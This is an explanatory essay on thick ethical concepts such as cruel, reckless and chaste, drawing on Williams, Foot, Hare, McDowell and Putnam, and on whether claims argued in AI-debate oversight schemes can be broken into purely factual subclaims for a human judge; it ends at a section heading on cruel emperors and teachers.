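# Thick ethical concepts and the limits of breaking AI debates into factual subclaims

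## What thick terms are, and how an AI debate is broken into subclaims

Thick terms are words that both describe and evaluate, such as *cruel*, *reckless*, *tactful* and *courageous*. Someone who calls an act cruel says roughly that one person made another suffer and did not mind, and also condemns the act. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers have disagreed over whether a speaker could in principle do this in two sentences, one that only describes and one that only evaluates.

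The disagreement matters for AI debate, a method of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue before a human judge. The debaters break a hard claim into smaller ones, called subclaims, until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide. Many claims that people would like to settle this way use a thick term, such as the claim that an action was reckless, that a system is safe, or that a decision was fair. Purely factual subclaims would leave the judge with only facts to check, but they can settle such a claim only if the facts together determine whether the thick term applies.

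### Thin, thick and descriptive terms

Thin terms express an evaluation with little or no description. The usual examples are *good*, *bad*, *right*, *wrong*, *permissible* and *ought*. Someone told only that an action was bad learns that the speaker is against it, but almost nothing about what happened. Purely descriptive terms, such as *square*, *gold*, *wombat* and *unequal in income*, express no evaluation.

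Thick terms both evaluate and describe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen gives the example of *selfish*. To call an act selfish is to evaluate it as bad in some way and to describe the agent as having given herself a significant degree of priority over others. *Courageous*, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, praises a person and describes her as willing to face risk. Besides virtues and vices, thick terms include words for actions (*murder*, *betray*), habits of thought (*gullible*, *dogmatic*) and works of art (*gaudy*, *banal*).

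A thick term is a word, and a thick concept is the meaning it expresses. Some philosophers think the evaluation belongs to the word and not to its meaning, much as an ethnic slur carries contempt that the neutral name for the same people does not. They think a neutral word with the same meaning could exist, even where English has none.

Descriptive terms are harder to define than the examples suggest. Defining them as the terms that state facts would prejudge the disputed question of whether evaluations can state facts too. Väyrynen doubts that a neutral writer can do much better than the philosopher Frank Jackson's proposal, which is to list the terms that people would generally place on the "is" side of the contrast between *is* and *ought*, and count everything else as evaluative. Jackson thought it might be vague whether *honest* belongs on the list, so a debater who offered "the witness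 was honest" as a plain statement of fact would be relying on that vagueness.

The border between thick and thin concepts is also blurry. In *Thickness and Theory*, Scanlon (2003) took up Samuel Scheffler's observation that ethical theories routinely use notions such as well-being, consent and privacy, which all have considerable empirical content. Scanlon concluded that thick and thin concepts differ in empirical content at most by degree, and suggested that the deeper difference is how rich an evaluative outlook a concept carries. This blurry border matters less for debate, because the judge has to make an evaluation whether the subclaim contains *wrong* or *cruel*.

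### Where the label comes from

The word "thick" reached ethics through anthropology. In the late 1960s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys, each rapidly contracting his right eyelid. One is twitching involuntarily and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice. A thin description covers only the movement, while a thick one includes the intention and the shared code that make the second movement a wink. Clifford Geertz, in *Thick Description* (1973), made this the model for ethnography and stressed that such descriptions can have many layers. A third boy might parody the wink, or practise the parody before a mirror, and his eyelid would still move in the same way. None of these descriptions needs to praise or blame anyone.

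Bernard Williams added the evaluation in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He applied "thick" to ethical notions such as treachery, brutality and courage, which seemed to him to express "a union of fact and value". He picked out two features of these concepts. First, the world guides their application, in that people who have learned such a concept can agree that it fits a new case, and can also get it wrong. Second, they guide action, since the fact that an act would be brutal or cowardly often gives someone a reason to act or not to act, though other reasons may outweigh it.

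R. M. Hare had drawn a similar line in 1952, between primarily and secondarily evaluative words. He explained how one word could both describe and evaluate by saying that its descriptive content determines which acts it applies to, and that it also carries a prescription. "That was brutal" then amounts to saying that the act had a certain character and that one ought not to do acts of that character. If Hare was right, every thick term could have a descriptive equivalent, which is a description free of evaluation that applies to exactly the same cases. Williams saw no reason to expect one, because he thought nobody could follow how such a word is used in new cases without grasping its evaluative point.

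### Two versions of the fact-value distinction

The phrase "purely factual" hides an ambiguity, because philosophers separate facts from values in a strong way and in a weak way.

On the strong version, descriptive terms express beliefs and can pick out facts, while evaluative terms do neither and instead express attitudes, or commend, condemn and instruct. "Lying is wrong" would then resemble the command "Don't lie", which is neither true nor false. This version comes from non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes Hare's. The weak version only separates evaluative terms from all other terms, and leaves open whether an evaluation can also state a fact.

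Thick terms cause trouble mainly for the strong version. Whether a killing was murder seems to be a matter of fact, but calling it *murder* also seems to condemn it. A. J. Ayer treated words like *hideous* and *virtue* as purely evaluative, with no factual content. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, treating *murder* the same way would mean that there is no fact about whether anyone has committed murder. Most non-cognitivists instead say that thick terms have both factual and non-factual content. Someone who accepts only the weak version avoids the problem, because they can hold that "this was murder" is both evaluative and true.

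If the strong version is correct, only the descriptive subclaims in a debate can be right or wrong. If only the weak version holds, a judge may well get an evaluative subclaim right, and the reason to avoid it must be something else, such as how often people disagree about evaluations or how easily a skilled speaker can sway them. The weak version is therefore safer for defining an empirical-only decomposition, which is a breakdown of a claim that contains no evaluation, either in the subclaims the judge decides or in the rule for combining them.

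Researchers already sort disagreements about AI along these lines. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces disputes over AI risk to factual, causal, evaluative and definitional roots. In a dispute about AI companionship, the evaluative and definitional roots turned up more often than expected, because the speakers differed over what human connection is and whether an artificial version could count. This kind of disagreement is hard to put in a single category, because "genuine connection" looks like a thick term, and defining it already involves taking a view on what is valuable in it.

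### How an AI debate works

AI debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for them to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes debate as the leading proposal for solving this problem.

The basic procedure comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate. The scheme depends on its designers' explicit assumption that lying in such a game is harder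 than refuting a lie.

Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The debate never covers beaches or flight times, because it follows only one branch of the huge tree of possible points and counterpoints. That branch is still evidence about the whole tree, because Alice wanted to win and would have taken a better branch if she had known of one. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot judge a professional's move but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players. The inference from one branch to the whole tree is weaker if one side is much stronger than the other, or if both are weak.

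Irving and colleagues also state the idea mathematically. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that takes a question q and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In a debate of two moves, Alice makes a statement x and Bob replies with y. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when there is some x for which H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each further move adds another "some" or "every" to this condition, in alternation. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

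A judge can settle a debate about counting primes with little work. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too. Bob names a half with a false figure, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge does some addition along the way and then checks whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies, since human judges are not algorithms.

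More recent protocols set explicit rules for breaking up a claim. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. An aggregation rule, which everyone accepts at the outset, turns the verdicts on the subclaims into a verdict on the claim above them. Bob either contests one subclaim, which Alice must then divide, or objects that her claim is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. After a set number of rounds, a human judge decides whether the subclaim they have reached, called a leaf, is true.

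In their example, an AI system writes a research paper in the quantitative social sciences and claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Each subclaim states that one published paper is correct and supports the assumption. The aggregation rule is a majority vote. This example still involves evaluation, though not ethical evaluation, because *justified* is an evaluative word. The subclaims omit the word because the rule treats the assumption as justified if most of the papers are correct and support it.

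### Why designers want leaves that a judge can check

A debate needs to end in evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Two systems that have seen a coin land could argue forever about whether it came up heads, and a judge who never sees the coin would learn nothing. Irving and colleagues built a small experiment around this requirement, in which two AI players saw an image of a handwritten digit and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9 percent from six pixels chosen in a debate between an honest player and a liar who had to commit to one false answer in advance.

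A pixel's brightness, the primality of a number and the score in a game of Go are all plainly descriptive. The vacation debate includes evaluations. In the version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), one debater objects that Bali is "way too hot" and says that Alaska is "pleasantly warm" in summer. The judge can settle these claims easily, but only because the holiday and the preferences are the judge's own.

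Judges' weaknesses are another reason to make the leaves factual. Irving and Askell expect debate to make good judges better, but think it could make biased ones worse, because a debater can win by appealing to a prejudice. They suggest that people might judge more reliably when debaters keep to calm, factual statements, though they add that the opposite might be true. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises a similar worry, that exposing a flaw in an argument is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. A persuasive speaker can exploit the word *reckless* more easily than a laboratory's reading of a soil sample.

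A subclaim is a good leaf if the judge can decide it correctly. This is different from the subclaim being factual. For example, a person may easily recognise cruelty but be unable to interpret a table of toxicology results.

### Irving and Askell's remark about facts and values

Irving and Askell themselves wrote that human values are bound up with so much factual detail that "we cannot cleanly separate facts from values when building ML [machine learning] models." Their example concerns a model's factual accuracy rather than the meaning of thick terms. A rule that refers to gender, they observe, needs a model that recognises gender accurately. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that several commercial gender classifiers had an error rate of 1 percent on white men but up to 34 percent on black women. A system that misclassifies people will misapply a rule against discrimination, however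 well the rule is worded.

This is a point about engineering. A system needs to know a great deal about the world before it can act on any value, so its designers cannot give it values first and knowledge later. The point does not imply anything about whether the meaning of *cruel* or *reckless* can be separated into description and evaluation, and a philosopher who thinks every thick term can be separated this way could accept it.

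### A playground, and three questions to keep apart

A consultant warns a town council that the lead in a playground's soil is dangerous, but the council reopens the playground anyway. Two AI systems then debate, before a human judge, whether reopening it was reckless.

The debaters would naturally turn at once to the lead readings, the wording of the warning and the number of children who play there. Whether this strategy can settle the matter depends on three independent questions.

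Separabilists hold that a thick term such as *reckless* has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts, which one can in principle separate. Inseparabilists hold that the term is a single unit of meaning with no such parts.

Even if the word does split into parts, those parts might not all be factual. One might be "and the council ought not to have done it", which is no easier to check empirically than the original charge. The supposedly descriptive part might also contain another evaluative word, such as *unreasonable*.

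And does a debate need its leaves to be factual at all, or does it only need leaves that a human judge decides reliably?

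## The argument that an outsider could not apply the word

If *reckless* had a descriptive equivalent, the judge in the playground debate could decide whether the council acted recklessly without evaluating anything. The debaters would state the equivalent, break it into factual subclaims and argue about those. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell published the best-known argument against this possibility. He argued that people who did not grasp why a community admires chastity, or condemns recklessness, could never learn which cases the word covers. He was replying to R. M. Hare, whose account of thick terms had already survived a challenge from Philippa Foot.

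### Hare's two-part view

C. L. Stevenson shared Hare's view that a thick term describes an act and also commends or condemns it. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, both held that to apply a thick term to something is to say that it has certain descriptive qualities and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them. The "because" is important since, as Debbie Roberts points out in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011), a tactful remark is good on account of having some descriptive quality, not just good in addition to having it.

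Hare also held that someone who judges an act good because it has a certain quality must, as a matter of logical consistency, judge any other act with that quality good too. Roberts infers that a speaker who calls a remark tactful because of some descriptive quality T must from then on call everything else with T tactful, so T picks out exactly the things the speaker would call tactful. The speaker evaluates only once, when adopting the standard, and afterwards can apply the word just by checking for T.

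For *reckless*, the description might be "exposing other people to a danger that one knew about and could easily have avoided". If Hare was right and this description was correct, the debaters would only need to show that the council's decision fitted it.

Hare conceded that English rarely has a neutral word for the descriptive part of a thick term. But he thought a speaker could make one by saying *rude* in a special tone of voice or putting it in scare quotes, which would cancel the condemnation and leave the description. In this sense, he thought the evaluation was detachable.

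### Foot's inference to "rude"

In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) argued against the claim that any moral argument may break down, leaving two people who agree on all the facts but disagree about what is right, even though neither has made a mistake. Hare's account seemed to allow this because, on his view, facts support a moral conclusion only when combined with a principle, such as "stealing is wrong", which an opponent can always reject.

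Foot replied with an example from etiquette. Behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. It may be disrespectful only by convention, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, or by nature, as when he pushes another person out of the way. Suppose a man admits that his behaviour caused this kind of offence but denies that it was rude. Foot would ask him what sort of behaviour *would* be rude. If he answers "walking slowly up to a front door", he is no longer talking about rudeness, so his answer is not even an eccentric opinion about it. He could not even apologise for walking slowly, since he would have to admit that it had offended nobody.

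Foot concluded that nobody can consistently accept the description and deny that the behaviour was rude. Since *rude* is a word of condemnation, an evaluation follows from a description, contrary to the rule, usually credited to David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is". Foot allowed that a person could refuse to use the word at all because he rejects the whole practice of praising and blaming people for their manners. He would never enter an argument about what is rude, so no such argument with him could break down.

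Hare replied in 1963 with a parallel inference. *Kraut* is a contemptuous word for a German. If "this behaviour causes offence by indicating a lack of respect" entails "this behaviour is rude", then by the same reasoning "Hans is a native of Germany" entails "Hans is a kraut", which leads to the absurd conclusion that anyone who knows where Hans comes from must despise him. People who do not share the contempt say "German", and Hare thought that people who did not share the condemnation in *rude* could likewise use a neutral substitute.

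Slurs may be a poor model for thick terms, however. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, Pekka Väyrynen writes that someone who says "Pam believes that the show is lewd" does not condemn the show, but someone who says "Pam believes that Hans is a kraut" seems to share in the contempt. But Hare's reply does not need slurs, because some thick terms express values that many people reject. Suppose that "this is an overt sexual display" entails "this is lewd", which entails "this is bad in a certain way". Then anyone who accepts the first statement must accept the last. Yet plenty of people accept the first and reject the last without seeming to contradict themselves.

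This shows that something is wrong with the chain, but the first step may not be the problem. A dried plum is still a prune even if someone hates the word *prune* and never uses it. Perhaps the display is still lewd even if some people avoid the word *lewd*. Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy use the prune example in this way against Hare. The example comes from Foot, who used it five years before Hare's reply to make a different point. She thought that refusing to call something rude was *unlike* refusing to call a dried plum a prune, because refusing to call something rude meant rejecting a practice and not just a word.

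Hare could still say that the condemnation belongs to the word *lewd* and not to the proposition it expresses. In that case the facts would entail the proposition but not the condemnation.

Foot and Hare disagreed over whether someone who accepts the description has to condemn the behaviour. They agreed that a description can settle whether the behaviour is rude, which is what a debate would need. If they were right, factual subclaims could establish that the word applies, provided the description is factual. The description in Foot's example may not be factual, because deciding what counts as a lack of respect may already take some evaluation.

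### McDowell's argument, premise by premise

McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) attacks the point that Foot and Hare had in common. Its targets are Hare and J. L. Mackie, who both denied that values are part of the world. As Roberts explains, this left them with a two-part account of applying a value word, in which a person detects a value-free feature of the world and takes up an attitude towards it. McDowell called separating these two parts "disentangling".

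He asked readers to imagine a virtue as a fairly close-knit community understands it, and an outsider who does not share the community's outlook. With chastity as the virtue, the argument runs as follows:

1. If *chaste* can be disentangled into an attitude and a description that covers exactly the same cases, then an outsider could learn which cases it covers without understanding why the insiders admire chastity.
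2. An outsider could not learn this without understanding why they admire it.
3. So *chaste* cannot be disentangled in this way.

The first premise holds because, if "chaste" had a descriptive equivalent, an outsider could watch the insiders, notice that they call something chaste whenever it has a certain feature, and look for that feature in new cases. The outsider could ignore the attitude, since it wouldn't affect which things the word applied to.

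The second premise rests on a judgment about what is plausible. Suppose a widow remarries after a month, or two married people exchange passionate letters but never meet, and the insiders have never discussed such a case. It seems the outsider would need some idea of what the insiders value in chastity to predict what they will say.

The conclusion is that *chaste* has no descriptive equivalent, which is compatible with the word having descriptive content. An act can be selfish only if the agent gives some priority to her own interests, and McDowell could accept many necessary conditions of this kind. Whether an act is chaste can also still depend on the facts. Most philosophers accept that the evaluative *supervenes* on the non-evaluative, meaning that two cases cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If one widow's conduct is chaste and another's is not, something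 else about the two must be different.

McDowell thought that supervenience does not imply a descriptive pattern behind every value word. It guarantees a descriptive difference between any chaste act and any unchaste one, but these differences need not form a pattern. In the passage Roberts quotes, McDowell says that however long a list of the cases we make in descriptive terms, "there may be no way" to group just those cases together in those terms. An outsider cannot tell from a list of past cases whether the word applies to the next one.

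Hare rejected the second premise. In 1997 he argued that an outsider could work out whether insiders would call a new act chaste by noticing how it resembles earlier cases. He tried to show that a suitable description exists by using "chaste", in quotation marks, as a neutral word for exactly the acts that insiders call chaste. McDowell had already warned that people might be able to learn such a word only if they had first mastered the evaluative one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not rule out some other way of learning it. Hare and McDowell therefore disagree about whether someone who does not know what is supposed to be good about chaste acts can see how they resemble one another.

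### Williams's anthropologist

Bernard Williams adopted the argument and traced it back further. According to Roberts, he first heard the idea behind it from Iris Murdoch and Foot at a seminar in the 1950s.

An obvious objection is that anthropologists learn to use the concepts of communities whose values they do not share. Williams agreed, but said that the anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the concept. She may think chastity worthless, as long as she can temporarily see the world as someone who values it does. Koons (2001) sets out a stronger version, on which using a moral concept competently requires having the feelings that go with it. Even Williams's weaker condition conflicts with Hare's account, because if the description alone determines which acts are chaste, the anthropologist should not need to imagine valuing chastity.

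On Williams's version, a judge in an AI debate who rejects a community's values can still decide correctly whether an act was chaste by that community's standards, while on the stronger version such a judge could not be relied on, however good the debaters were. We would need experiments to find out whether a language model, which has read a great deal of insiders' writing, meets even the weaker condition.

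Williams used thick concepts to argue that people can have ethical knowledge and can also lose it. He thought that because the world guides how people apply a thick concept, some people can be better than others at seeing whether it fits. A friend who points out that a plan would be cowardly may tell someone something they had not realised. He saw no such role for advisers when the concept is thin. Few people would conclude that abortion is probably wrong because a professor of ethics thought so, if they could not follow the professor's argument. If Williams was right, a judge is more likely to learn something from a debate about whether the council was reckless than from one about whether it acted wrongly.

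The knowledge Williams had in mind is fragile, however. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society, as uniform and unreflective as a society can be, whose members use only thick concepts and never ask whether their ways of judging people are good. Allan Gibbard later gave such a society an invented word of praise, *gopa*. Its members can know that an act is gopa, just as other people know that an act is cowardly. If one of them asks whether it is *good* to classify acts in this way, she needs a thin concept to ask it. Williams wrote that "reflection can destroy knowledge" because he thought such reflection tends to disturb or replace the traditional concepts. If she no longer has the concept of gopa, she can no longer know that anything is gopa, even though she has made no mistake and forgotten no facts.

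This conclusion depends on a disputed view of how thick and thin concepts are related. Suppose that calling an act gopa implies that it is good. Then an outsider who can show that the act is not good can also show that the insiders are mistaken. Williams denied the implication because he thought the insiders did not have the concept *good*. Many philosophers think instead that nobody can grasp a thick concept without already grasping a thin one. If so, the insiders had the concept *good* all along and would not lose the concept of gopa by using it. People may also keep a concept after rejecting the traditional value that went with it. Many people who think there is nothing admirable about chastity know what *chaste* means but have little use for the word.

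### Shapelessness

The outsider argument does not explain why the outsider would fail. The usual explanation is shapelessness, the thesis that the cases a thick term covers share no pattern that can be stated without evaluation. On this explanation, the outsider cannot find a descriptive pattern in chaste acts because there isn't one, and what the acts share is evaluative.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples of cruelty from Margaret Little that make the idea plausible. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget to ask a friend to a party. These have little in common physically, and the last involves no action at all. They may all cause pain, but so does a spinal tap, in which a doctor draws fluid from a patient's lower back with a needle, and that is not cruel. Little thought that nobody could say what the cruel examples have in common,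 and why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

One could improve the description by adding that the pain must be unnecessary, or that the person causing it must not care enough about it. The first addition would exclude the spinal tap, and the second might include the forgotten invitation. But "unnecessary" seems to mean that nothing *worthwhile* required the pain, and "enough" seems to mean as much as one *ought* to care, so both additions improve the description by bringing evaluation back in.

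A different difficulty is that each new fact about a case can reverse the verdict, and there seems to be no limit to the facts that might do so. In Simon Kirchin's example, which Väyrynen also quotes, it might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a small child who badly wants it. If the chocolate might rot her teeth, refusing may be kind. If someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, sharing it may be kinder. *Tactful* is similar. Roberts observes that it can be tactful to leave a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself, and that even a rude interruption is tactful if it stops someone from making an embarrassing mistake.

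If thick terms such as "cruel" are shapeless, this is a problem for a debate's aggregation rule, which everyone has to accept at the outset in the protocol from Li and colleagues. The facts of the case still matter, and the judge can still check them one by one. But any rule stated in purely factual language would eventually give the wrong answer in some new case, and someone would have to use the concept itself to notice the error. A rule written for a single case might avoid this, but the debaters would need to understand cruelty to know which facts to put in it.

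The strength of the evidence for shapelessness depends on which of two versions of the thesis, distinguished by Väyrynen, is at issue. On the weaker version, no descriptive pattern is part of the *meaning* of a word like *cruel*, so speakers could not find one by reflecting on what they mean. On the stronger version, no such pattern exists at all, even one that people might discover by investigation. Little's examples fit the weaker version well, but the stronger one does not follow from them. Väyrynen found no direct argument for the stronger version in the literature, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. Roberts, who is more sympathetic to shapelessness, says that nobody has a decisive argument for or against it.

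### Which views the argument refutes

The outsider argument applies to only some forms of separabilism, though philosophers have often treated it as a refutation of them all. Its first premise applies only to a view on which description alone fixes where the word applies. Hare held such a view, but a separabilist need not. The meaning of *chaste* might have distinct descriptive and evaluative parts, with the evaluative part helping to determine which acts are chaste. An outsider who understood only the descriptive part would then misapply the word, as McDowell predicted, even though its meaning had two parts. Several separabilists build evaluation into the word's meaning for this reason.

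Simon Blackburn offered an example in which the evaluation is only a matter of tone. People who despise fatness say "fat" with a sneer, but they might not sneer at the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire his other qualities too much. An outsider who knew only that the sneering word applied to fat people would wrongly expect it to apply to him. Yet the description and the sneer are easy to tell apart. Roberts adds that if someone could write a manageable list, in non-evaluative terms, of all the considerations that exempt a person from the sneer, then "fat, and without any of these exempting qualities" would be a descriptive equivalent, and the outsider argument would apply again.

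The argument can also count against an inseparabilist who thinks that *chaste* is a single unit of meaning but happens to cover exactly the same acts as some description. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this view is unusual but consistent, and the outsider argument would refute it. So the argument is about whether descriptive equivalents exist, and only indirectly about whether thick terms have parts.

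This makes the argument more relevant to debate than its limited success against separabilism suggests. Debaters who want factual leaves and a factual aggregation rule need a factual test that gives the right answer, whether or not the word splits neatly into two parts.

Such a test might exist without anyone knowing it. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O. Nobody could have found this out by reflecting on the meaning of the word *water*, but the two terms refer to exactly the same stuff. Similarly, some complicated psychological description might fit all cruel acts and no others. An outsider who learned it could predict what insiders would call cruel without understanding what is bad about cruelty. McDowell's second premise needs the stronger version of shapelessness to exclude this possibility, and there is no direct argument for that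 version.

An undiscovered equivalent would not help a debater today. A very capable AI system might find one, but the judge would need a reason to believe it was correct. Chemists could support their claim about water with a theory that explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt. It is less clear what could support a proposed description of cruelty. The most obvious check would be to compare the description with many cases that people already recognise as cruel or not cruel, but the judge would have to rely on the ordinary concept to do this.

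### How anyone could learn a word without a pattern

The strongest reason to expect a pattern is that people manage to learn these words, as Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with a case much like Kirchin's chocolate. Someone judges an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that more lives were lost as a result. Kirchin took such reversals as a sign that no pattern exists, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith stress how closely moral judgment follows descriptive information.

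*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out the rest of their case. A child hears a word applied to a limited number of examples and can soon apply it to new ones. They argue that the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and the child has picked up on it. The common feature may be complicated, and may take the form "either this, or that, or the other". But if cruel acts were related only at random, the child could not apply the word to new cases, and it would be incredible that different speakers agree as often as they do.

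They support this with what they regard as a platitude, that words apply to things because of how the things are. People appeal to it whenever they demand consistency. Defenders of abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who oppose contraception as unnatural have to explain why they do not oppose spectacles. These challenges would make no sense if it were acceptable to apply a moral word to one case and withhold it from another with no relevant difference between them.

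Tsu defends shapelessness with several other accounts of how people learn words. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people were quicker to identify a robin as a bird than to identify a penguin as one, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples rather than look for a feature that all birds share. People may also learn rules with exceptions, as when they assume that a bird can fly until they hear that it is a penguin. McDowell's own answer was that speakers share a form of life, including a sense of what is funny, outrageous or significant. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner may watch several such performances, see what they have in common, and still not know why they count as pious.

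These accounts weaken the claim that learning *requires* a common pattern, but they do not show that no pattern exists. All birds have something in common biologically, whether or not people use it to recognise a robin. Tsu is careful about this, and says that McDowell needs only the claim that there might be no pattern, while his opponents need the stronger claim that there must be one.

Another of Tsu's examples is harder to reconcile with shapelessness. People apply the word *jade* to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu concludes that one word can apply consistently to very different things, and dismisses "either jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial kind of pattern. But a laboratory could use this trivial pattern to settle whether a stone is jade. A debate about cruelty could use a similar list if it were complete and reasonably short,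 but nobody has produced one. Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection to Jackson, Pettit and Smith that a pattern simple enough for a child to learn ought to be simple enough for someone to write down.

### Pain, old age and other words that are hard to define

Väyrynen doubts that this has much to do with evaluation. Nobody can say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, yet *painful* is not an evaluative word. Philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even *horse* and *red* in other terms. If *cruel* is equally hard to define, this may only show that most words are hard to define. The difficulty would not show that *cruel* has an evaluation built into its meaning, or cause special trouble for people who separate facts from values.

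This is a good objection to some of the philosophical conclusions drawn from shapelessness, but it is less reassuring for someone designing a debate. If no other words can replace *cruel*, then a debater cannot break "this was cruel" into subclaims that avoid the word, whatever the reason. However, the comparison also suggests that this may not matter. A judge can often tell whether someone is in pain without being able to define pain, so a claim that cannot be broken down further may still make a good leaf.

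Väyrynen also argues that many apparent cases of shapelessness come from ignoring context. Old redwoods and old bumblebees differ greatly in age, so there is no age that all old things share. But in a conversation about redwoods, "old" may simply mean above a certain number of years. Thick terms vary with context in the same way, since a gift that would be generous from a pauper may not be generous from a millionaire. Suppose that selfishness is preferring one's own happiness to some larger amount of happiness for others. Once the context settles how much larger, the selfish acts are the ones that exceed that threshold, and someone could grasp the threshold without thinking about selfishness.

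Words with several dimensions are harder cases, but Väyrynen thinks many of them work the same way. People disagree about how much originality, clarity and rigour matter in a good philosopher, but a hiring committee still has to settle on some weighting. Once it has, an outsider could probably predict which candidates it will prefer.

The same might be true of *reckless* in the playground debate. If the context fixed how likely and how severe the harm to the children had to be, and how much inconvenience the council should have accepted to avoid it, the lead readings and the wording of the consultant's warning could settle whether the word applied. But Väyrynen allows that some contexts fix no standard and that people can disagree about which standard is appropriate. One debater might say that any avoidable risk of lead poisoning is too much, and the other that a small risk was worth taking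 to give the children somewhere to play. They could agree on every soil reading and still have this evaluative disagreement.

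## Putnam's case that fact and value are entangled

If two debaters agree on every soil reading but disagree about whether the council was reckless, they seem to agree about the facts and disagree about values. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002) accepted that a particular dispute can be described this way. But he thought factual and evaluative content are "entangled" in much of what we say. He therefore rejected the idea that every statement is either factual or evaluative, and that people can argue rationally only about the factual ones.

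### Distinctions and dichotomies

An ordinary distinction applies to the cases people drew it for and may not apply to others. For example, statements in chemistry differ from other statements, but nobody concludes that all the others share some important feature. A dichotomy, as Putnam uses the word, is supposed to apply to every meaningful statement, and philosophers expect it to settle large questions. He was following John Dewey, who attacked what he called "dualisms". Putnam had found, when teaching Dewey, that people tend to mistake the attack on dualisms for an attack on distinctions.

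Putnam models his case on the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. Analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what their words mean, while synthetic ones, such as "robins have feathers", are not. The logical positivists, whose movement grew up around a circle of philosophers in 1920s Vienna, thought that every true statement in science had to be one or the other, so they had to classify the law of conservation of energy as analytic or synthetic. But physicists shape their concepts partly to fit experiments and partly to keep their theories elegant, and W. V. Quine argued that nobody can sort the sentences of a science into those that report facts and those that record conventions. He described our inherited beliefs as "a pale grey lore, black with fact and white with convention".

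Putnam thought Quine went too far in denying that there were any analytic truths. The sentence about bachelors is still trivially true, so the analytic-synthetic distinction holds in a modest form. But it cannot explain why mathematics is certain, as the positivists had hoped it would.

Putnam accepts that we can pick out the judgments that use *ought*, *wrong*, *virtue* and perhaps a dozen similar words in an ethical sense. But he argues that this does not show that these judgments cannot be true, or that all other judgments are plain descriptions.

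### How the positivists' notion of a fact failed

Putnam traces the stronger view to a narrow idea of what a fact is. David Hume thought an idea could represent a matter of fact only by resembling it, as a mental picture of an apple resembles an apple. No idea resembles wickedness in this way, so Hume concluded that there is no fact that ingratitude is wicked, only the blame people feel when they think about it.

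The positivists had a similar view at first. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap held that every factual statement could be translated into statements about the speaker's sense experiences. He dismissed ethical statements as nonsense because they could not be translated this way and were not analytic either.

This was hard to reconcile with physics. Physicists had accepted atoms and were discovering the particles inside them, but nobody could translate a statement about an electron into a list of sensations. By the end of the 1930s Carnap allowed words like *electron* into science without a definition, as long as the theory as a whole helped to predict experience. But if a sentence about electrons doesn't have to be tested against observation on its own, then an ethical sentence can't be ruled non-factual just because it fails that test. The economist and philosopher Vivian Walsh extended Quine's image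 by suggesting that, for all the positivists could show, a theory that was black with fact and white with convention might also be red with values.

This removes a reason for believing in the dichotomy but does not show that it is false, and Putnam acknowledges that its defenders have found other reasons. Bernard Williams held that only a perfected physics would describe the world as it is independently of anyone's perspective. Putnam replies that this distinction does not separate facts from values, because such a physics would contain neither the word *green* nor the word *cruel*, and so would exclude "grass is green" as well as "Peter is cruel".

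### Cruel emperors and cruel teachers

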